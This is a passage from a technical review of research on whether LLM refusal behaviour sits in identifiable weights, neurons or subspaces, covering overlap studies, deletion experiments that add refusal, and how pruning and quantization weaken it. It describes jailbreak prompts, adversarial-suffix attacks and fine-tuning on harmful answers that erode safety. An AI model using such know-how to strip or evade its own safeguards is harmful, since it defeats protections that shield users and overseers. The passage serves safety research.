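|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.29–0.42 → 0.17–0.24 | 0.57–0.72 → 0.27–0.35 | 0.62 → 0.16 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.28–0.42 → 0.15–0.24 | 0.55–0.70 → 0.25–0.33 | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | – | – | 0.58 → 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.30–0.42 → 0.20–0.26 | 0.56–0.69 → 0.28–0.37 | 0.57 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.35–0.46 → 0.21–0.26 | 0.57–0.69 → 0.26–0.37 | 0.48 → 0.14 |

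Wanda's score includes each weight's size, which is the same for every dataset, so some of its overlap would occur whatever the datasets contained. Its higher overlap therefore does not make it the better method. Magnitude scoring does not use the data at all, so it would reach a perfect overlap of 1 on any ten datasets, and that overlap would not be evidence about safety. Convergence is informative only for a region that also meets the other two criteria.

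Li and colleagues could not reproduce SafeLayer's results. SafeLayer's first stage compares the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, layer by layer. The activations began to diverge at about the same depth with all ten datasets. But Lee and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts, so this divergence is weak evidence that some layers are devoted to safety.

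The second stage is meant to find exactly where the safety layers end. It scales the weights of a growing run of layers and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues used phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge. Neither reproduced the published results. The refusal count should have peaked at the last safety layer, but in Llama 2 it peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, depending on the dataset.

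### Sampling, source and type of harm

Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source, PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, so the experiment mostly measures how much a region changes from one sample to the next. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the source by adding datasets one at a time, using SafeNeuron on Llama 3 with the utility items removed. The overlap fell by 3.3 percent when the last dataset added was another PKU-SafeRLHF-QA sample, and by 23.7 percent when it was the original dataset.

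The source therefore matters, but most of the disagreement was already present among samples from the same source. The final overlap was 0.19, which means that those nine samples had an overlap of only about 0.25 before the original dataset was added. Larger samples might reduce the disagreement, which would be worth testing before concluding that no stable region exists.

This instability also occurs outside safety. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can substantially change which part of a network a search identifies.

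Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one type of harm, five for SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve for SafeNeuron. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets whose requests were closer in meaning produced more similar regions (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). For SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda correlations are based on just ten pairs of datasets, and those for SNIP on Llama 2 7B were not statistically significant. Still, the pattern suggests that SNIP and Wanda partly pick out weights that respond to the topic of a request.

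*Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, most of the 20 MLP units that mattered most to refusing harmful requests in general also mattered to refusing requests about suicide. But the top unit for harmful requests in general was not among the top 500 for suicide, and the top unit for suicide ranked only 11th on the general ranking.

Regions for different harms could still have similar effects when deleted. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind one type of harmful answer, the other types became rarer too.

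### How much can ten regions share?

A ten-way overlap is much lower than the overlap between two regions, even when all ten agree well. Suppose each of ten regions contains 1,000 weights. They share a core of 700, and the other 300 weights in each region appear in no other. Then

pairwise overlap = 700 / (700 + 2·300) = 0.54

ten-way overlap = 700 / (700 + 10·300) = 0.19

Li and colleagues do not report what share of each region is common to all ten datasets, but their figures put limits on it. The following calculation is not theirs, and it requires the regions to be the same size. This holds for SNIP and Wanda before the subtraction because both select a fixed percentage of weights. Let n be the size of each region, c the number of weights in all ten, s = c/n the shared fraction of each region, and J the ten-way overlap.

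For the upper limit, suppose the n − c remaining weights of every region appear nowhere else. This makes the union as large as possible, c + 10(n − c), so

J ≥ s / (10 − 9s), which gives s ≤ 10J / (1 + 9J)

The union contains at least one whole region, so it has at least n weights. Therefore J ≤ c/n = s, which makes J the lower limit for s.

With J = 0.29, SNIP's lowest value on Llama 2 7B, all ten regions have between 29 and about 80 percent of their weights in common. (The lower limit rises to 31 percent if we also consider that every weight not shared by all ten is missing from at least one region.) For Wanda's lowest value on the same model, 0.57, the range is 57 to 93 percent. The overlaps between pairs of regions, which Li and colleagues also computed, would help narrow these ranges.

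Chance can't explain this much agreement. Two random selections of 1 percent of the weights would overlap by about 0.005, and ten would have almost no weights in common. However, the shared weights could be ones that matter to any text, so the figures after the subtraction are more relevant.

Those figures also need careful interpretation, because the subtraction can lower the overlap without making the datasets disagree more. In the example, suppose 400 of the 700 core weights also matter to ordinary tasks and no other selected weights do. Removing those 400 lowers the ten-way overlap from 0.19 to 300/3,300, or 0.09. Yet each dataset still finds the same 300 safety-specific core weights, plus the same 300 weights outside the core that it found before.

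The difference between pairwise and ten-way overlap also matters when comparing papers. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher stability, but its figures are pairwise. The researchers used linear probes to select MLP units that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Averaged over ten models, the units selected with two different harmful datasets overlapped by 0.90, and those selected with different random seeds by 0.77. If ten such regions shared a common core and the rest of each region's weights were unique to it, the ten-way overlaps would be about 0.65 and 0.40, which are within the range that Li and colleagues found before the subtraction. Behrouzi and colleagues also kept the harmless prompts the same in the dataset comparison, and their probes may detect harmful content rather than the cause of refusal.

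### Directions in weight space

Safety might depend on particular directions in a layer's output even if no fixed set of single weights is responsible. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. They used five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights and compared three changes:

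- the alignment update, which is the difference between the base model and the published chat model
- the useful update, from training the chat model further on math problems
- the harmful update, from training the chat model further on harmful answers

Ponkshe and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the alignment update, then kept only the part of the useful or harmful update that lay along those directions. The main directions generally preserved more of both updates' effects than random directions did. If they served safety alone, they should have preserved much of the harmful update's effect and little of the useful update's. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions.

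The effects were not equally large, though. The table shows Llama 2 7B with half of the directions kept.

| Measure | Chat model | Main directions | Random directions | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math accuracy, useful update | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness (1 to 5), harmful update | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 3.41 |

The main directions accounted for 52 percent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21 percent for random ones. For math, the figures were 60 and 50 percent. So in this model the directions seem to matter somewhat more to safety than to math. This imbalance was smaller in three of the other models and reversed in Qwen2.5 7B. The differences in math accuracy were also only a point or two.

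Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of 80 percent math problems and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the main alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together, so the removal did not selectively remove the harmful part of the update.

They also compared the main directions of the three updates with one another. If Q_A and Q_B hold the main directions of two updates, k_A and k_B in number, their overlap is

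overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ·Q_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

The overlap between two subspaces (sets of directions and their combinations) is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if the smaller lies entirely within the larger. Alignment makes a model safer and harmful training makes it less safe, so a subspace that served safety should appear in both updates. But the harmful update overlapped most with the useful one. In a second version, the researchers replaced the chat models with base models they had trained only on safe answers. The safety update then overlapped most with the useful update, not the harmful one.

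This is good evidence that no large set of directions is used only by safety training. It is weaker evidence against a small set, because the measure covers the directions that account for most of each update, and a small part specific to safety would hardly affect it. The useful and harmful updates also started from the same model and used the same training settings, which could make them similar regardless of content. The results also don't rule out a few scattered safety weights, which need not form a subspace of this kind. Wei and colleagues chose directions by their activity during refusals rather than by how training had changed the weights, and they could remove refusal with little loss on multiple-choice tasks.

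### No safety region, or several?

Li et al. and Ponkshe et al. both suspect that safety comes from parts of the model that also have other functions. The main counterargument is that many different sets of weights may serve the same function, so each dataset may lead to a different but valid set. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several circuits can each reproduce a network's behavior exactly.

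The best evidence for the reply in a language model comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They studied a task in which GPT-2 must name the person who receives a drink, and searched for sets of connections between components that could perform this task on their own. They penalized reusing connections so that the searches would find different sets. Two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both answered every question correctly with an overlap of only 0.04. Across 20 searches, the sets had only 11 connections in common out of 7,382.

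But those 11 connections alone reached over 90 percent accuracy, and three of them reached 87 percent. When Chen and colleagues excluded these three from the search, they could no longer find a set that handled the whole task well, though they could find a separate set for each of its two sentence patterns. Sets with almost no overlap can therefore still share a small core that produces most of their accuracy.

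Low overlap also doesn't show that two sets are interchangeable. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analyzed the same GPT-2 task with thousands of combinations of reasonable settings. The typical pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections, and their behavior agreed barely more often than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Chen and colleagues, who trained each set to perform the task. Mahale used the circuits that standard methods selected, about a third of which had only ten connections.

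There may also be fewer interchangeable groups of units for answers the model is confident in. In an exploratory analysis, Yavuz found separate groups of units that could each change the answer in 13 of 15 cases where the model's preference for it was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was strong. If a chat model is very confident when it refuses a blunt request, there may be fewer interchangeable groups for that refusal than for a borderline one.

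Deletion tests could distinguish between the explanations. If datasets A and B lead to partly different regions, researchers could delete the weights found only with A, then those found only with B, and compare each result with the effect of deleting matched random weights.

| Explanation | Delete weights found only with A | Also delete weights found only with B |
|---|---|---|
| One region, blurred by sampling error | little effect | little effect |
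| Each set contains necessary parts | refusal falls | refusal falls further |
| Each set can do the job alone | little effect | refusal collapses |
| Each set serves its own kind of request | refusal falls for requests like A's | refusal falls for both kinds |
| No weights are specific to safety | refusal falls only if utility does | refusal falls only if utility does |

If sampling error is the explanation, larger datasets should also increase the overlap, and deleting only the weights that both regions share should remove most refusals.

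Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models that accept both images and text for units that cause refusal. They used harmful text requests from three collections, silenced the units they found, and repeated the search for up to three rounds to find backup units. Silencing all the units they found, an average of 88 per model, lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same collections. It also lowered refusal on a fourth collection, which is evidence against the idea that each dataset leads only to units for its own kind of request.

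The overlap study did not include such deletions, and Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and a model's actual safety to future work.

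## A causal test of seven ways to score neurons

Even perfect agreement between two rankings doesn't show that the selected weights matter, because both rankings could be wrong. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested seven rankings by deleting what each selected and measuring the damage. Two methods that trace a model's output back through its layers were generally much better than scores based on weight size or activity at finding parts the model could do without. The same two methods could also make chat models refuse more, but this considerably weakened the models' other abilities.

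### Deleting rows from both ends of a ranking

Eswar and colleagues deleted whole neuron rows by setting each row's weights and the constant added to its output to zero, so that the row always outputs zero. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million such rows in its attention and MLP layers, and each method ranks all of them in one list. The researchers did not retrain the models afterwards, so nothing could repair the damage.

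They ran each test in pairs. They deleted the lowest-ranked rows from one copy of the model and the highest-ranked rows from another. If the ranking is right, the first deletion does little harm and the second does a lot. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had used the same pairing on image classifiers, where they altered regions of a picture instead of parts of the network. Eswar and colleagues summarize each pair as

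gap = perplexity without the highest-ranked rows − perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows

The first ranking is random, the second uses the average size of a row's weights, and the third uses the average size of its output (mean activation). The fourth adds up the Wanda scores of all the weights in a row. The fifth and sixth are layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, and the seventh, called the consensus, averages a row's ranks under those two. Every method that needed calibration data used the same 128 short passages from Wikipedia.

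### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to show which pixels had led a classifier to its decision. Their method starts with the network's output and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then divides those shares among the layer below that, and so on. The total stays the same at every layer. If output i of a layer is y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … and has already received relevance R_i, then input j receives

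R_j = Σ_i (W_ij·x_j / y_i) · R_i

Suppose an output of 10 is the sum of two contributions, 12 and −2, and has a relevance of 5. The inputs then receive relevances of 6 and −1, which add up to 5. The second is negative because that input lowered the output. A row's score is the relevance that reaches its output.

Attention layers also multiply computed numbers by one another, which this rule does not cover. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explain that AttnLRP, the variant Eswar and colleagues used, gives each of the two factors half of the product's relevance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that each factor's share then depends on the order of multiplication. For example, in 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network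 multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Yet setting any one of them to zero removes the whole 24. In BERT, an older language model, You and colleagues found that a simpler variant, which treats the attention weights as constants, better matched the effect of removing parts of the input.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Li and colleagues used to look for truth neurons, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It addresses a weakness of ordinary slopes. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though x accounts for the entire output. Averaging the slope along the path from a baseline x′ to the actual value x avoids this:

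attribution_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in output. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual values.

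This partly solves the backup problem from earlier. In the two-weight network with the loss max(0, 1 − (a + b)), the slope with respect to each weight is −1 for the first half of the path from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1 and 0 for the second half, so each weight receives −0.5 instead of zero. But a backup that is inactive until the main component fails would still score close to zero, because its activation hardly differs from a zero baseline.

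In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 gradient computations, while Eswar and colleagues used 16 steps.

### Perplexity after deleting 30 percent of the rows

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is the average over eight standard tasks after deleting the lowest-ranked rows. The last column compares the ranking computed from 8 passages with the one computed from 128. A value of 1 means the order is identical.

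| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest 30% deleted | Perplexity, highest 30% deleted | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67.1% | – |
| Random | 762,000 | 645,000 | 31.6% | – |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8% | – |
| Wanda, summed over rows | 360,000 | 976,000 | 28.5% | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 140,000 | 931,000 | 29.9% | 0.994 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2% | 0.913 |
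| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 38.3% | 0.965 |
| Consensus | 66 | 1,540,000 | 39.2% | 0.945 |

Relevance propagation, integrated gradients and the consensus clearly found more expendable rows than the other methods, but none of the models remained useful. Relevance propagation kept perplexity about 900 times lower than random deletion did, yet the model was no more accurate. The choice of method matters more in practice at 10 percent deletion, where accuracy was 58.4 percent with integrated gradients and 27.8 percent with the adapted Wanda.

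The gap summarizes these results poorly because it mostly reflects the damage from deleting the highest-ranked rows. Magnitude has a larger gap than mean activation (976,000 versus 791,000), even though deleting its lowest-ranked rows did more harm than deleting random ones. A model with a perplexity in the hundreds of thousands produces gibberish, so differences at that level mean little.

The top of the ranking matters most for locating a behavior, and the methods differ less there. Deleting the top 5 percent raised perplexity to 653,000 with integrated gradients, 611,000 with relevance propagation and 715,000 with mean activation. Random deletions of the same size gave an average perplexity of about 100 in one set of runs and 5,600 in another. Mean activation therefore finds important rows, but it fails because it ranks other important rows near the bottom.

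The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the 10 percent of rows chosen by either the adapted Wanda or mean activation did not raise perplexity from 19.0, while removing the 10 percent chosen by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. At 15 percent, perplexity jumped to about 15,000 with the adapted Wanda but reached only 69 with integrated gradients.

Eswar and colleagues also argue that rows on which relevance propagation and integrated gradients disagree are especially informative. Deleting rows that only relevance propagation ranked in its lowest 30 percent gave a perplexity of 28, compared with 66 for the consensus. But the two methods' lists overlap so much that this set should contain only about 10 percent of the model's rows, and deleting the lowest 10 percent under the consensus gave a perplexity of 16. Unless the researchers added rows to make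 the sets equal in size, the comparison favors the smaller set.

### Choosing layers and choosing rows within them

A ranking can do little damage simply because it selects rows from layers that have many to spare. A layer-matched control tests this by deleting as many rows from each layer as the ranking did, but choosing them at random. If the control does as little damage, the ranking's choice of rows within layers has added nothing.

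| Perplexity, lowest 30% deleted | Chosen rows | Random rows, same number per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, relevance propagation | 830 | 459 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients | 98 | 1,301 |
| Qwen3 8B, relevance propagation | 724 | 649 |
| Qwen3 8B, integrated gradients | 229 | 3,239 |

In both models, the rows chosen by relevance propagation did only slightly more damage than the random ones, so its advantage over the simpler scores in this test seems to come from how it spreads deletions over the layers. Integrated gradients also chose well within layers. Eswar and colleagues compare these controls with the consensus, which did much better than either, and conclude that the choice of layers does not explain the result. Their conclusion holds for the consensus but not for relevance propagation alone.

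The way the deletions were spread over layers probably also explains much of Wanda's failure. Sun and colleagues call Wanda's comparison of scores within rows crucial for language models. When they used it to delete half the weights of Llama 2 7B, average accuracy fell only from 59.7 to 56.2 percent. Eswar and colleagues instead added up the scores in each row and compared the sums across the whole model. The sums were larger toward the end of the network, so the deletions fell more heavily on earlier layers, whether or not those layers had rows the model could do without. Deleting whole rows is also harsher than deleting scattered weights.

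The result therefore applies to an adaptation of Wanda, not the original method. Ranking rows only within each weight matrix and deleting the same share from every matrix would test the score more fairly.

### Stable rankings and unfamiliar states

The adapted Wanda ranked rows almost identically with 8 passages and with 128 (a correlation of 0.9998), but deleting its lowest-ranked rows destroyed the model. Relevance propagation had the least stable ranking of the five methods that use data, yet it was far better at finding expendable rows. Wanda's stability and its high overlap between safety datasets are both unsurprising, since the sizes of the weights don't change with the data.

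A stable ranking is therefore not necessarily valid. A ranking with some instability can still be useful, even when different safety datasets select different weights. Several rows may have nearly equal scores, so their order can change from sample to sample without much effect on the result.

One objection to any deletion test is that removing parts of a network puts it in a state that never occurred in training, so the damage may reflect the unfamiliar state instead of the importance of what was removed. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection to tests that alter an image's pixels, and chose to judge attribution methods by their mathematical properties instead. Eswar and colleagues reply that both deletions in a pair remove the same number of rows, so subtracting one perplexity from the other cancels the effect of the unfamiliar state. That would work only if the effect added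 the same amount to both perplexities, which is unlikely when one is 66 and the other is 1.5 million. A better answer is that removing the same number of random rows ruined the model, so the size of the deletion can't explain the consensus's much lower perplexity.

### Adding refusal by deleting rows

Finding rows that matter for predicting text is easier than finding rows that matter for one behavior. Eswar and colleagues tested the harder task with CAST, an existing dataset that pairs harmful prompts with similar harmless ones on five subjects: hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law. They tried to add refusal, rather than remove it, by deleting rows that make a model comply.

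They measured a model's inclination just before it starts to answer:

margin = score for refusal openings − score for compliance openings

The refusal openings include the first tokens of phrases such as "Unfortunately", and the compliance openings include "Sure". Relevance propagation or integrated gradients then shows how much each row contributes to the margin. A negative contribution means the row favors compliance.

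The procedure averages these negative contributions separately over 64 harmful prompts and their 64 harmless partners. It converts each average to a rank between 0 and 1 within the row's layer, then computes

row score = rank on harmful prompts − rank on harmless prompts − λ · rank on ordinary text

The last term protects rows that matter for general language, and λ sets how strongly. Suppose λ is 0.5 and three rows have the following ranks.

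| Row | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Ordinary text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The method deletes row A first because row B supports compliance with any request and row C is too important for ordinary text. This serves the same purpose as the set difference but subtracts ranks instead of sets.

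The intact Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 49 percent of the hate prompts. Deleting the rows selected by relevance propagation, integrated gradients or the consensus raised refusal on hate and crime prompts to between 82 and 95 percent, while the edited models refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless prompts. Deleting the rows selected by mean activation lowered refusal of hate prompts to 12 percent.

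Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of λ and the share of rows to delete, and reported the one with the most refusals among those that met their limits on over-refusal and perplexity. They seem to have chosen it using the same prompts as for the reported results, which would make those results look somewhat better than they are. Neighboring settings gave refusal rates that differed from the reported ones by about 0.1 to 0.2.

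They ran layer-matched controls for relevance propagation on this model, with three random sets of rows per subject.

| Subject | Rows deleted | Refusal, chosen rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medicine | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Law | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

Relevance propagation's choice of rows within layers clearly mattered here, unlike in the perplexity test. In a similar control on Qwen3-4B, *Perturbation Probing* found that 50 random units from the same layers as the selected ones had almost no effect.

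However, the difference in the table is probably too large, because the method avoided rows that matter for ordinary text and the control did not. In a separate run on the same model, deleting 2 percent of rows at random raised perplexity to 32 and reduced math accuracy to zero, while deleting the 2 percent chosen for hate prompts left perplexity at 13. The control models may therefore have refused less partly because they could no longer write a refusal. This is most likely for medicine and law, where the control deleted 10 percent of the rows. A fairer control would delete random rows that matter about as much for ordinary text as the rows the method chose.

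It is also unclear whether the edits changed much more than the opening words. The margin is based on typical refusal openings, and the classifier that counted refusals responds to similar phrases. To address this, Eswar and colleagues tested the models on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful questions. The edited Llama models refused 76 to 98 percent of its hate and crime questions. But deleting random rows, without matching the layers, gave refusal rates of 78 percent on hate and 84 percent on crime, so high refusal rates on SorryBench don't show that the method found the right rows. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, random deletion did not raise refusal on these questions, so the evidence from those models is stronger.

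### Different rows with the same effect

The top 1 percent of rows selected by relevance propagation and by integrated gradients overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent in all four chat models, compared with about 0.5 percent for a random selection. Deleting either set still increased refusal. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", where many separate sets of rows can serve the same purpose. They call each set sufficient because deleting it is enough to produce refusal, but they do not claim that any set is necessary.

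But the deleted rows favored compliance, and the result suggests that the two sets were not redundant for compliance. Deleting either set made the model refuse, which would not have happened if the remaining set were enough to keep it compliant. Compliance with many of these prompts therefore depended on both sets.

A simple sum can produce this pattern. Suppose ten rows each push toward compliance with a strength of 1, and the rest of the model pushes toward refusal with a strength of 8. The model complies, because 10 is more than 8. Deleting any three of the ten rows makes it refuse, because 7 is less than 8. Three non-overlapping sets of rows can therefore each cause refusal when deleted, even though none is a backup for the others.

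A separate experiment could test whether refusal itself has backups. It would use each method to select the rows that favor refusal, then delete the two sets separately and together. Reversing the signs in the procedure would allow this, but Eswar and colleagues withheld any code or selections designed to remove refusal, to prevent misuse.

The selected rows also varied with the subject. In Qwen3 8B, the rows for hate and crime overlapped by 0.45 and those for medicine and law by 0.29, while the overlap between the two groups was at most 0.13. No method was always best. Integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but on the two larger models each method produced more in five.

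### Over-refusal, math and general ability

The edited models refused few of CAST's harmless prompts but many harmless requests that sound dangerous. On OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of such requests, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. The edits therefore made the model more cautious in general, not just better at refusing harmful requests.

The edits for hate and crime reduced math accuracy from 51 percent to between 17 and 29 percent. Perplexity rose by only 2 to 4, so a fluency check would have missed most of this damage. Eswar and colleagues use "specific" to mean that random rows in the same layers do not have the same effect. These edits were not specific in the stricter sense of leaving other abilities intact.

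For medicine and law, relevance propagation required deleting 10 percent of the rows, and the model lost most of its general ability. Math accuracy fell to zero, and MMLU accuracy dropped from 68 to about 23 percent, roughly chance level. The intact model had refused only 2 percent of the legal prompts, so the edit had to create a behavior that was almost absent.

Eswar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the amount of deletion these subjects require, whatever the method. But with integrated gradients, deleting only 1 percent of the rows was enough to reach refusal rates of 58 percent for medicine and 54 percent for law, with perplexity still at 13. Even so, math accuracy fell to 18 and 6 percent, respectively.

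### Controls for a claim about location

Eswar and colleagues recommend that researchers report whether a deletion has the intended effect, whether deleting random rows in the same layers has the same effect, what happens to the model's other abilities, and whether the result holds in other model families. Weaknesses in their experiments and earlier ones suggest more specific controls.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
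|---|---|
| Delete random rows from the same layers, matched for importance on ordinary text | Any similar deletion would have had this effect |
| Report perplexity and sample answers for the control models too | The control model was simply too damaged to show the behavior |
| Delete the next rows in the ranking | The rows just below the cutoff matter equally |
| Replace each row's output with its average instead of zero | The rows supply only a constant signal |
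| Test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | The model has become more or less cautious in general |
| Choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another | The settings happen to suit the test prompts |
| Delete two methods' selections separately and together | One selection is a backup for the other |

Running all 70 combinations of model, method and subject in the refusal experiments took about six days on a single GPU, so compute is not a serious obstacle, at least for models of this size.

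## Refusal after pruning and quantization for deployment

Engineers who compress a model to fit on a phone or laptop want to preserve its behavior, unlike the researchers in the experiments above, who deleted weights to change it. These engineers often check only perplexity and general benchmarks. Heavy compression usually makes chat models refuse fewer harmful requests, but it also damages many other abilities. Light compression mostly has small effects, increasing refusal in some cases and decreasing it in others. It is still unclear whether refusal declines because compression removes or alters the weights that importance scores link to refusal.

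### How quantization changes weights

Pruning deletes some weights, while quantization changes almost every weight slightly. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, a 4-bit method can represent 16 values, so it might round each weight to the nearest value in steps of 0.1. No weight moves by more than 0.05. Eight bits allow 256 values, and no weight moves by more than 0.003, which helps explain why 8-bit models usually behave much like the originals. At 4 bits, a weight of 0.04 becomes zero, so coarse quantization also deletes the smallest weights, as magnitude pruning does.

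Two common 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use calibration data to limit the damage from quantization. GPTQ, much like SparseGPT, adjusts the weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. AWQ uses the activations to identify the most important weights and stores those more accurately. Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, a file format that supports quantization from 8 bits down to about 2.

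### Early results from 2024

According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's aggregate trustworthiness score. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) measured several kinds of harm separately in Llama 2 and Tülu 2 models. Magnitude pruning brought the toxicity score of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model close to zero, but only because the model had stopped producing language and the classifier rated gibberish as harmless. Social bias on questions with fixed answers, which a model can answer without generating text, stayed the same or increased under the other pruning methods. Quantization changed toxicity and bias much less than pruning.

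Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) reported in *Pruning for Protection* that light pruning could make a model safer. They used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three chat models, then tested the models on 225 harmful tasks, each placed inside ten jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around refusal). Llama 2 7B Chat refused more often as sparsity rose to 20 percent, with an average increase of 8.5 percent, but at 30 percent sparsity it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna 1.3 also improved as sparsity rose to 20 percent, while Mistral 7B Instruct, the least safe of the three before pruning, hardly changed.

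Hasan and colleagues counted incomplete and incorrect answers as successful attacks, so the gain did not come from the pruned models failing to answer. The pruning was also milder than the 20 percent sparsity figure suggests, because it applied only to the attention layers. These hold about a third of the weights in Llama 2's transformer blocks, so the pruning removed less than 7 percent of the blocks' weights.

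But the ten jailbreak prompts were the same for every version, and a fixed attack can stop working just because the model has changed. Hasan and colleagues also ran an automated search for adversarial suffixes on ten requests. It succeeded on four with the unpruned Llama model, five at 10 percent sparsity, four at 20 percent, none at 30 percent and four at 40 percent. They regard the result at 30 percent as significant, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09, and the effect was gone at 40 percent. Quantization may follow the same pattern. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Belkhiter and colleagues found in 2024 that quantization made models more robust to attacks transferred from other models but more vulnerable to direct ones.

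### Refusal after removing whole layers

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* tests a much harsher treatment, removing whole layers, on four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The researchers scored each layer's importance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, so a layer that hardly changes the direction of its input scores low. They then removed the lowest-scoring 12.5 to 25 percent of layers.

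The refusal test used 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Refusal of the unsafe prompts fell to between 29 and 51 percent. A balanced score averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0.5, so the table shows how much of the margin above 0.5 each pruned model kept.

| Model | Layers removed | Balanced score, intact | Margin above 0.5 kept | Math score kept |
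|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 of 16 | 0.83 | 39% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.73 | 37% | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.74 | 29% | 6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2 of 16 | 0.85 | 64% | 2% |

The models lost nearly all their ability to do math and call software functions, but they could still tell unsafe prompts from harmless ones fairly well. The result therefore does not suggest that refusal is unusually fragile. A sixth of the calibration examples came from a set of harmful requests mixed with ordinary ones, so a complete absence of refusals from the calibration data cannot explain the loss in refusal. However, the layer score does not measure which answer the model gives, so including those examples may have done little to protect refusal.

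Models this damaged need retraining before use, and the choice of retraining data changed how often they refused. The intact Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts but also 51 percent of harmless ones. Retraining on an equal mixture that included safety examples brought refusals of harmless prompts back to 59 percent after a short run and 52 percent after a longer one. A mixture without safety examples cut them to 6 percent, but the model then refused only 50 percent of unsafe prompts. SmolLM2 showed the same trade-off. It refused 75 percent of unsafe prompts and 21 percent of harmless ones after retraining on one mixture, and 43 and 8 percent after retraining on another.

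The balanced score barely reflects this change. It is (0.97 + 0.49)/2 = 0.73 for the intact Qwen model and (0.50 + 0.94)/2 = 0.72 for the version retrained without safety examples. A developer who looked only at this score would conclude that retraining had restored the model's safety, even though the retrained model answered half of the unsafe prompts.

### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

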